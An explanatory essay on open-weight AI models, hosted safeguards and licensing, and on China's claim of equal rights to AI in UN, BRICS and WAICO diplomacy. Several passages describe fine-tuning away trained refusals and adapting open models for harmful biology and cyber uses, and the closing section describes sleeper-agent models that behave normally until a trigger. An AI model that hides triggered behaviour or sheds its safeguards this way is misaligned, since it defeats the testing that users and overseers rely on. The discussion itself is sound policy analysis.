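# Open release of advanced AI models, safety controls and the claim of equal rights to AI in US-China diplomacy

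## What an open AI model is

An open AI model is an AI system that people outside the company that built it can download, run on their own machines and alter. With many of the best-known systems, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, users instead send requests over the internet to computers that the developer or a partner controls, and receive only the answers. Companies in China and the United States both publish open models. Since 2023 the Chinese government has made openness part of its foreign policy, alongside the claim that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. Many Western governments, laboratories and researchers fear that publishing the most powerful models would put dangerous abilities beyond anyone's control. Much of the disagreement is about what a company hands over when it publishes a model, and whether it can ever take it back.

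### Weights

A language model writes one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. It runs the text so far through a long series of multiplications and additions to give a probability to every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers in those multiplications. They start out random. During training, the developer's computers feed the model enormous amounts of text, measure how badly it predicted each next token, and adjust every weight slightly to improve the prediction. Later rounds of training reward useful answers or working code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, describes weights as "the set of learned parameters that overlay the model architecture". The architecture is the plan of which calculation follows which.

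Nobody writes the weights by hand, and they are mostly unreadable, so an engineer cannot find and delete a passage about computer viruses in the file. But anyone who has the file and the software to run it, which is usually public, has the working model.

Two recent open models each have more than a trillion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Ergo, which Amazon launched on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). Both use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides the weights into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. Kimi uses about 104 billion weights per token, and Ergo uses 55 billion. This reduces computation but not storage, since the whole file must still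 be available.

Kimi's file is about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight and about 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, and a single machine with a consumer graphics card has essentially no chance of running it, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Ergo is smaller, but its compressed version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, and the uncompressed version needs sixteen. Anyone can download these models, but running them takes a company, a university, a government or somebody willing to rent servers.

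Most open models are much smaller. Hugging Face, the American platform where developers post models for download, found in its summer 2026 survey that models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, among models whose size it knows. The diplomatic argument is mostly about models above 100 billion weights, which account for 1% of those downloads, according to the summary in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

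### Closed, open-weight and open-source

A closed model is one that users can reach only through a service run by its developer or a host the developer has licensed. Software companies connect to it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is available through Anthropic and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that nobody can download it.

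An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in late October 2026, and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that until the weights were available, "open-weight" described an intention, and no outsider could check the company's performance figures. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, as promised.

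"Open-source AI" is a stricter term, though people often use it for any model with downloadable weights. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it, changed or unchanged. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to publish three things:

- the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the model;
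- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The definition does not insist on the data itself. Where a developer cannot share some of it, a full description will do.

Ergo does not meet this standard. Amazon has released neither the training data nor the code, as International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026) explains, and a company that sells access to AI models needs a separate deal with Amazon if its corporate group earns more than $20 million a year. Users must also follow an acceptable use policy. Kimi's licence has a similar $20 million threshold for firms that offer the model as a service. It also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to show the model's name in their interface, according to Metro Libre's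 *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Most users will never reach these limits, but a licence that requires some users to ask permission is not open source in the strict sense.

Very few developers meet the strict standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. It describes one project that went much further, in which a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The difference matters to a country that hopes to build its own AI, because with the weights alone it can run and adapt a finished product but cannot retrace how the developer made it.

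### What a developer keeps, and what it gives up

Every request to a hosted model passes through computers that the developer or its partner runs, so the developer can monitor and control its use. The developer can watch for suspicious patterns, such as a customer repeatedly asking for help breaking into a network, and close that customer's account. It can also filter requests and responses, change those filters quickly for all users, and withdraw the model.

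Anthropic put most of this into practice in its November releases. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations that pass a verification programme can use it, apart from customers of one Anthropic security product. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 blocks legitimate requests about 55% less often than the previous version did, so the company keeps adjusting how strict the blocking is. It has said it will not retire the model before 9 November 2027. TecAdmin took all these details from Anthropic's announcements.

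These safeguards alone do not make a hosted model safe. Users can lie about who they are or spread a project over several accounts, and a filter stops only what it detects. But after each failure, the developer can try again to prevent misuse.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer cannot update the safeguards in copies that people have already downloaded. A later improvement to its filter protects only its own service. A person running a downloaded copy sends nothing to the developer, which therefore has no traffic to monitor and no account to close. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* says that the original developer has "less ability" to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, though "no ability" would be more accurate for a private copy on somebody else's machine.

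Withdrawing a model fails for the same reason. The developer can delete its download page, but other people can repost the files. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that open-weight models cross borders through decentralised channels that often nobody can monitor. They note that China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41% of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies.

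The developer still has the licence, which a court may enforce against an identifiable business with revenues to lose. The $20 million clauses are aimed roughly at such businesses. The licence offers very little protection against an anonymous criminal.

Customers often want the developer to lose this control. Amazon (2026) reports that its customers say open weights put them in charge of their own AI, whether they run the model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. The supplier's government also cannot make it switch the model off, because the supplier has no way to do so. Open weights help outside researchers too. Loke and Casper argue that a Chinese laboratory and an American one could check the same model without having to trust each other, because anyone can test the published weights directly. This is harder with a closed model, where the tester sees only what the host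 allows.

### Fine-tuning, safeguards and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. A developer takes the published weights and adjusts them using a much smaller set of examples than the original training needed, until the model does better on those examples. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, used an earlier open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi K2.5, as the base for its own proprietary coding model, according to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. Airbnb told congressional investigators that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" where open ones offered "full flexibility". Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to Hugging Face's autumn survey as reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Fine-tuning can also serve harmful purposes. Loke and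 Casper cite research in which people with small computing budgets and varying expertise improved open models and adapted them for harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, and how well they survive publication depends on where they sit. Filters and monitoring run on the host's computers, so they are not released with the weights. A trained habit of refusing certain requests is part of the weights, but the new owner can try to train it away. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never becomes good at the task. Moonshot did some of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related data, and reports that the model scored 81.0% on an in-house hacking test, against 90.5% for a version without the measures. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight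 hacking ability in new Kimi model* contrasts this with surface-level guardrails, which a third party can modify or strip out. Restoring a missing skill is certainly harder than removing a filter, but a model that scores 81% still has much of the skill. No outsider has verified the figures, and fine-tuning can add skills as well as remove refusals.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer of the "student" model sends the "teacher" model a large number of questions and uses the answers as training examples. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes distillation as a way to lower the cost of training a powerful model. A company may routinely distill its own models, but disputes arise when the teacher belongs to a competitor. American officials accuse Chinese developers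 of copying American models in this way. Distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so keeping a model closed does not fully protect its capabilities from being copied. The host can look for customers who seem to be collecting answers for distillation and cut them off, which is another control that exists only for hosted models.

### Who publishes weights in late 2026

The table lists recent models from leading developers in the two countries. Several companies appear twice because they publish some models and hold back others.

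| Developer | Model | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published | TechNode |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | Published | Amazon |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V4 | Published | The Wire China |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8-27B | Published | 凤凰网 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | Closed | TecAdmin |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo | Published | Anews |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Published | Amazon |
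| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open | Published | Amazon |
| Reflection AI (US) | Beam | Published | Amazon |
| Thinking Machines Lab (US) | Inkling 2 Small | Published | Amazon |
| Google (US) | Gemma 4 | Published | The Wire China |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Neon | Closed | TecAdmin |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss | Published | The Wire China |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | TecAdmin |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | TecAdmin |

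OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their flagship models closed, but other American companies publish large models, so the common description of China as open and America as closed is about half right. The American companies that publish large models tend not to be those three, and some have other products to sell. Nvidia makes chips, and Amazon rents out computing power and designs its own chips. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that Amazon concedes its Ergo model does not match the best closed models.

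Moonshot, by contrast, has published the model it calls its most capable, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also releases weights. For most of 2026, Chinese releases were far larger than American ones. Hugging Face's summer survey found that the biggest new Chinese open model in each of the first seven months had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, while the biggest original American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of those months. Most American open releases above 100 billion weights in that period were adapted from Chinese models.

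But Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely adapted in the world, launched Qwen4-Max in November as a closed model. Some Chinese developers have also begun to attach safety conditions to what they publish. The American government endorses open models in its AI Action Plan. The table may go out of date, because a company can publish this year's model and keep next year's closed.

The dispute between the two governments starts with whether models should be open. In its diplomacy, China calls for AI technology to circulate openly and for all countries to have equal rights to it. But verifying customers, monitoring use and withdrawing a model all require someone to withhold the weights and decide who may use the model and for what. Opening the most capable models to every country would remove those controls, while keeping the models closed lets a few companies, and the governments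 with authority over them, decide what access everyone else gets.

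## China's claim that all countries have an equal right to develop AI

China's government holds that no small group of countries should decide what AI the rest may have. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs made this case in October 2023 in a short policy statement, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and Chinese diplomats have repeated it since. The statement's central claim is that every country should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", regardless of its size, power or "social system". AGORA's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a copy in a database of AI laws and policies, dates the statement to 18 October, one day after the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

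The claimed right would belong to countries, not to people or companies. "Social system" is a diplomatic phrase for a country's form of government, so a group of democracies that shared AI only with each other would violate the principle. The words "should have" make the claim a proposal for what the rules ought to be, and no treaty gives countries such a right today.

### Three claims in one document

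The equal-rights sentence does not specify what other governments would have to do. The rest of the Initiative contains three answers, which would require very different things of the United States.

An equal right to develop AI could mean that countries must not obstruct each other's development of it. China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In UN debates, a unilateral coercive measure usually means a sanction or trade restriction that a state imposes without the Security Council's authority. To meet this demand, Washington would have to lift its export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, and stop pressing its allies to adopt matching rules. It would not have to give anything away, since Nvidia would still charge for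 its chips. But Washington would probably lose more by meeting this demand than any other, because the chip controls are one of its main tools for slowing China's progress in AI.

In the Initiative, China also asks countries to share AI knowledge, make the technology public under open-source terms and help developing countries. The United States could not meet this request just by standing aside. It would have to train engineers, pay for computing or pass on technology. Much of that technology, including GPT and Claude, belongs to private companies, so the government would have to buy access, legislate or persuade the owners to share it. As the other leading AI power, China would owe the same help.

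China's remaining demand is for an equal say in the rules. It calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in AI development and governance, a stronger voice for developing countries, and discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. The United States would have to bring questions it now settles alone, or with a few allies, to a body where it is one of 193 members. The Initiative also favours decisions by consensus, which lets any member block a rule, so China would give up less control than the word "equal" suggests.

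Washington could grant any one of these demands and refuse the others. It could pay for AI courses in Kenya while withholding chips from China, or drop every export control and still refuse to negotiate rules at the UN. Grouping the demands under one phrase helps Beijing, because a government that mainly wants training courses ends up supporting a text that also condemns chip controls.

The right China claims has limits. In the same Initiative, China calls for testing AI systems by level of risk, keeping them under human control and preventing terrorists and criminal groups from misusing them. The Initiative does not specify who would enforce these measures.

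### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The United States acted first at the UN, where the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development on 21 March 2024. The summary in AGORA's *UN General Assembly Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024) lists digital divides, national regulation, data governance, human rights and capacity-building (the UN's term for helping a country acquire skills, institutions and equipment it lacks).

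China followed on 1 July with a resolution on capacity-building alone. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that most people, especially in developing countries, still lacked real access to AI. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports that more than 140 countries co-sponsored it.

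The two resolutions overlap despite the rivalry between their sponsors. China's reaffirms the American one by name and borrows its "safe, secure and trustworthy" formula. China also gave up much of its 2023 Initiative. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), replaces the equal right with "equal opportunities", which states should enjoy "while respecting intellectual property rights". Rich countries are to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so the technology's owners can refuse.

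The resolution also dropped the attack on coercive measures. Instead, the Assembly noted with concern that actions "inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development. The United States considers its export controls lawful, so it could accept that sentence without changing them. China kept a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which its diplomats can cite against chip controls. But the resolution covers only non-military AI, and Washington defends the controls largely on military grounds.

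On rule-making, the Assembly gave the UN an "important role" in capacity-building and asked for "meaningful participation" by developing countries, but it proposed no institution to govern AI. The resolution is mainly about helping developing countries, and South Centre (2024), a Geneva-based intergovernmental think tank run by developing countries, read it that way. It described the resolution's aims as cooperation on capacity-building and AI that is ethical, equitable and beneficial to all.

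### The wording in 2025

The language of rights returned in July 2025, when the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, declared in a joint statement on governing AI that all countries "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". This is firmer than the "should have" of 2023, but it omits the word "equal". The leaders based the claim on the right to development and on digital sovereignty, a state's authority over the data, networks and technology within its borders. They also called for cooperation to ease access to "critical components", which almost certainly include chips.

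The statement also reflects other members' concerns. The leaders warned that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people, could create new forms of dependence if "a few actors" controlled it. China would be one of those actors. The leaders also wanted copyright protection against unauthorised use by AI developers, fair payment for those whose work is used, and technical standards that do not shut out smaller companies and developing economies.

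Later that month China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The phrase "equal rights" does not appear in its thirteen points, which on their own read like a request for a large aid programme. In the plan, China called on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and asked the leading AI countries to build infrastructure, joint laboratories and training programmes with developing ones. It named the UN as the main channel for governance.

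China was still making this claim on 25 September 2025, when Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke in New York at the meeting that launched the UN's new dialogue on AI. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, put it under the heading of sovereign equality: all countries, regardless of "size, strength and wealth", have the right to AI development and may take part in decisions "on an equal footing". The list had ended with "social system" in 2023, and the change to "wealth" turns a complaint about ideological blocs into one about rich and poor countries, which more governments can share. Ma, who did not name the United States, then urged states to "resist the overstretching of the national security concept", a standard Chinese criticism of export controls, and to keep AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony".

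Two days earlier, China had proposed the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), also from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It covers health, education, science, industry and culture, and has no rights clause. Chinese officials seem to use the language of rights when discussing who makes the rules, and more practical language when they have something to offer. In June 2026, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning made a softer version of the equal-rights claim, saying AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries", as quoted in Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

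### The UN Global Dialogue and China's own organisation

States can now pursue the claim to an equal say through two institutions. One is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly mandated in a resolution adopted by consensus. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Every government may speak there, but the Dialogue is a forum for deliberation and cannot bind anyone.

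Most governments seem to care first about getting help with building AI capacity, judging by what they asked for. Before the meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Universal access to the technology was also the recurring theme that might produce commitments, according to EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

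Delegations were divided over human rights. The Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. The EU and Australia did, as did Uruguay, which shows that developing countries do not all want the same thing from AI governance.

A seat at this table may carry little power. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that someone asked the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, how the Global South could get more than "a performative seat". She conceded that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". A proposed UN fund for AI might give poorer countries something more tangible. But Donmez (2026) reports in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that Baerbock said in July it was too early to discuss figures.

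The United States is reluctant to give the UN more authority. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* notes that Council members disagreed in September 2025 about whether AI governance should be centralised or national. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised international control outright.

China has also founded an organisation outside the UN system, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO in July 2025, and for a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African states and twelve Asian ones. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan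 and Viet Nam sent representatives to sign two weeks later, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a notice from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By 10 November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement at home, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

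*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a telecommunications body of post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's stated objectives. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also attributes to Beijing an ambition to lead on global standards and infrastructure. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' announcement, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), gives the organisation's aims and its Shanghai seat but not its voting rules, which would show whether Togo has the same say as China.

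A new body outside the UN is hard to reconcile with some of China's earlier promises. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders, including China's, said that states must avoid fragmented and duplicated AI governance "at all costs". China proposed WAICO later the same month. Asked about WAICO's relationship with the UN a year later, the spokesman Lin Jian said that China remained committed to governance under the UN framework and that WAICO would follow the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. His support makes it harder to call WAICO an attack on the UN, but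 the two forums still have overlapping aims.

In November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, citing the South China Morning Post, notes that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains from China. Beijing risks little with the invitation, because if Washington declines, China can say that the American group is the exclusive one.

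### Why the claim has force

The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members. Nauru and the United States differ in power but have the same legal standing, and neither may legislate for the other. In AI, however, the leading states come close to legislating for others. A company in Jakarta that depends on American chips and American hosted models has to accept rules written in Washington without its own government's involvement.

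The UN General Assembly declared a right to development in 1986, with only the United States voting against it. This right gives a further reason to care about access to AI in particular. If AI becomes an ordinary input to farming, medicine and manufacturing, as electricity did, then denying a country access to it would also keep that country poor.

Rules made by those already ahead are also unfair. The leading companies trained their models before any international rule limited them. A new limit on training or sharing would let them keep what they have while restricting countries that had not started. The governments proposing the limit would also decide who is responsible enough to hold the technology, and would probably include themselves. Other countries cannot easily check that judgement, but they will suffer from AI-assisted cyberattacks and lost jobs whether or not they build any models.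 Guterres made the same point in Shanghai when he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

Sovereignty is a strong argument for giving countries an equal say, but a weaker one for freedom from obstruction, because it also protects a country that refuses to sell. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or other specific legal duty requires it. China has a stronger case under trade law, and in December 2022 it filed a complaint against the US chip controls at the World Trade Organization. The United States replied that it had the right to judge its own national security.

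The right to development also fits the claim less closely than Chinese and BRICS texts imply. Under the 1986 declaration it belongs to "every human person and all peoples", but China and BRICS speak of countries. A government that used AI mainly to watch its citizens would be exercising the country's right while doing little for the people who hold the right to development. The silence of the Group of 77 and China on human rights leaves this difference unresolved.

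### The nuclear comparison

States have argued before over equal access to a technology that can also do great harm. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination. The parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for those purposes. The treaty thus contains both a right to develop the technology and a promise of help, much like China's Initiative.

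But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ties the right to duties. Article IV protects peaceful nuclear work only if it complies with the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. Under Article III, countries without nuclear weapons must accept international safeguards, including inspections, to verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. China's Initiative lists good conduct, such as keeping AI under human control, alongside the equal right, but it does not make the right conditional on that conduct or provide for inspections.

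The nuclear treaty also shows that a right to develop a technology can leave much unsettled. Iran has long insisted that Article IV entitles it to enrich uranium, and American governments have denied that it does. Supplier countries have set their own export conditions through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which many developing states have resented as exclusive. China joined the group in 2004, so it evidently accepts that some technologies justify export controls by a limited set of countries.

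The nuclear comparison fails for model weights because inspectors could not count them as they count nuclear material. Nuclear material is scarce and physical, and processing it takes large plants. Weights are a file, which can be copied without anything going missing from an inventory. Chips and data centres are more like uranium, so inspectors under a nuclear-style regime could more plausibly monitor training than track models already published.

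The line between peaceful and military use is also harder to draw for AI than for nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to around 5%, while weapons generally need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. But the same AI model can help secure a hospital's network or break into it. Donmez reports that Guterres told the Geneva meeting that AI "does not respect that line" between civilian and military use. The China-led resolution of 2024 and the BRICS statement both avoid the problem by excluding military AI.

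The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. It lets five countries, including China, keep nuclear weapons while they pursue negotiations towards disarmament, and forbids them to all other parties. A similar AI treaty would license some countries to own frontier models and exclude the rest. China's equal-rights claim rejects this arrangement, so Beijing could hardly sponsor such a treaty without abandoning the claim, even though China would probably be among the licensed countries.

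### Objections and China's replies

Critics can fairly say that these commitments are mostly non-binding. The Initiative is one government's proposal, the BRICS statement is a set of guidelines, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. WAICO rests on a signed agreement, but an agreement among its members puts no duty on the United States. China responds by stressing practical action, and Ma made "real actions" one of his five principles. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and the use of a Chinese AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. The training offer is modest, at seven or eight places per country per year if divided among the 134 members of the Group of 77. The warning system may still be more useful to meteorologists in poor countries than any clause about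 equality.

A right to develop AI also doesn't include a right to receive a particular model, just as the right to start a newspaper doesn't oblige a rival to lend its presses. China's texts are consistent with this. In 2023 it called for open-source publication without claiming that anyone was entitled to a given system, and in 2024 it accepted technology transfer on agreed terms. By the same reasoning, Alibaba violated nobody's rights when it kept Qwen4-Max closed. But the freedom to develop AI is, alone, of very little use to a country with no data centres and few engineers. The case for helping such a country has to rest on need and fairness, because it doesn't follow from the equal right alone.

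Countries can have an equal right to develop AI and still face equal limits, just as all drivers have the same right to use the road and the same speed limit. A rule barring companies everywhere from publishing models that can help build a biological weapon would treat China, Kenya and the United States alike, and China itself uses the phrase "equal rules". Since the Initiative also endorses managing AI by level of risk, China could accept such a rule without contradicting itself.

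A limit that applies equally to every country can still affect some more than others. If nobody may publish a certain kind of model, countries whose companies have built one can still use it, while other countries lose their only cheap way of getting it. The limit would be easier to defend to those other countries if they helped to write it and had another way to use the model for legitimate purposes. This is an argument about the terms of a limit, however, and it does not give any country a veto over having one.

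China also wants the chips that American export controls restrict. It is the main target of those controls and describes them as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony by splitting supply chains, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026). The equal-rights claim lets China present its own complaint as one that all countries share. This is a reason to read the claim carefully but not to dismiss it, since governments often argue sincerely for principles that suit them. Consistency is a better test, and China does less well on it. Since April 2025 it has required export licences for several rare-earth metals, which it defends as lawful controls for national security and non-proliferation, much as Washington defends its chip controls.

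Other developing countries share part of China's complaint. BRICS leaders asked for access to critical components, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. But many also face obstacles that lifting the chip export controls would not remove. In the 2024 resolution that China drafted, the General Assembly called the lack of digital connections and skills "a fundamental challenge" in many developing countries. About 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2026, according to UN telecommunications agency figures cited by Stokel-Walker.

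## The case for releasing models openly

Open release is the part of China's AI programme that the United States also endorses, though the two governments disagree, mainly about whose open models the world should use. Supporters in both countries say that open release makes AI cheaper, lets users adapt models and keep their data at home, allows outsiders to check the technology, helps research and stops a few companies from controlling AI.

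### China's open-source clause in 2023 and 2025

In the 2023 Initiative, directly after its sentence on equal rights, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for global collaboration to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". The clause has no exceptions, so read literally it covers frontier models as well as translation tools. The Chinese drafters were probably using "open-source" loosely, since the Open Source Initiative did not publish its strict definition of open-source AI, which requires training code and a description of the data, until a year later.

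The 2025 Action Plan is longer and more careful. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports cross-border open-source communities and shared platforms, partly to "avoid redundant investment and resource waste". The ministry also calls for an "open-source compliance system" and "technical safety guidelines" for open-source communities, and it asks for the open flow of only "non-sensitive technology resources". It doesn't define any of these terms.

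The word "non-sensitive" implies that some technology need not circulate. The plan does not specify who decides what is sensitive, so in practice each government would decide for its own companies. A Chinese ministry that stopped a company from publishing its weights would have contradicted China's stated position under the 2023 wording, but under the 2025 wording it could call the model sensitive. Washington can use the same word, and it defends its chip controls in roughly this way. China would call that a pretext, but the plan contains no test for distinguishing a pretext from a good reason.

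Neither text mentions model weights. The plan also says developers should share "technical documentation and API documentation", but companies with closed models already publish API documentation because their customers need it.

China still uses the older, unconditional wording alongside the more cautious wording of the Action Plan. In November 2025, four months after the plan, China (2025) submitted the 2023 Initiative as its contribution to a UN panel on science and technology. China has since proposed an AI open-source community for the BRICS countries, according to ANI's *China urges open, inclusive AI development amid US national security concerns*.

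### What open release offers

Downloadable weights are enough for cheaper access, local adaptation and control over data. Researchers often need the training data as well. Weights alone allow some outside inspection and help spread power, but a full release does more of both.

**Open release makes models cheaper to use.** When only the developer can run a model, the developer sets the price. Once the weights are public, any company with suitable servers can sell access to the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones through an API, according to a congressional report that Uren describes. In August 2026, 60% of the token requests that Americans sent through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to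 different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

Openness explains only part of the gap. The figure of 30 is the extreme case, some of the cheaper models are also less capable, and the Manhattan Institute attributes part of China's position to state subsidies. Some licences also limit competition among hosts. The $20 million clauses in the Kimi and Ergo licences make large hosts negotiate with the developer first, which weakens the competition that makes open models cheap.

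China's foreign ministry said in July 2026 that China uses open-source models to lower costs for developing countries, according to People's Daily's *China will use AI conference to push inclusive, beneficial AI* (2026). Open release lowers the cost of the model, but somebody still has to pay for the chips and electricity.

**Adaptation and control over data.** A hospital or tax office may have records that it cannot legally send to an outside company. If it downloads a model's weights, it can run the model on its own machines. Banks and other regulated firms are especially keen on this, Pierre Stock of Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, told CNN (*Open vs. closed*, 2026). A closed-model vendor can offer much of the same protection by agreeing in a contract not to keep the data. But a government that fears the vendor's own government may not trust a contract that a foreign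 court would have to enforce.

Running a model locally also removes the delay of sending data to and from a distant server. A few tens of milliseconds matter to a rescue drone avoiding a wall, though not to somebody drafting a letter. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives this example and adds that a local model keeps working when the network fails. This argument favours small models, since no drone could carry the machines that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs. Brookings also points out that many users who adapt a model would gain little from knowing how its developer produced the weights.

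**Outside inspection.** Supporters often compare open models with open-source software, which runs much of the internet. A group of American technology companies argued in a July 2026 open letter, available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They said that outsiders can find faults in an open model, while a closed one may fail in ways that nobody outside can detect.

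Open weights are only partly comparable to open-source code. A programmer can find a mistake by reading code, but nobody can read weights that way, so testers learn about a model mostly by running it. Open weights still let them run as many experiments as they can afford, without the developer's permission, and examine the calculations inside the model as it answers.

A fault can also stay hidden from people who have a model's weights. Tim Fist, a technology-policy researcher, told a House committee in April 2025 about Anthropic research on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until, for example, a certain date arrives or they detect that they are running inside an American organisation. A tester who never creates the triggering condition will see nothing wrong. The training data and code would make such behaviour easier to find if the developer published them honestly, so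 the argument from inspection is one of those that full openness strengthens most.

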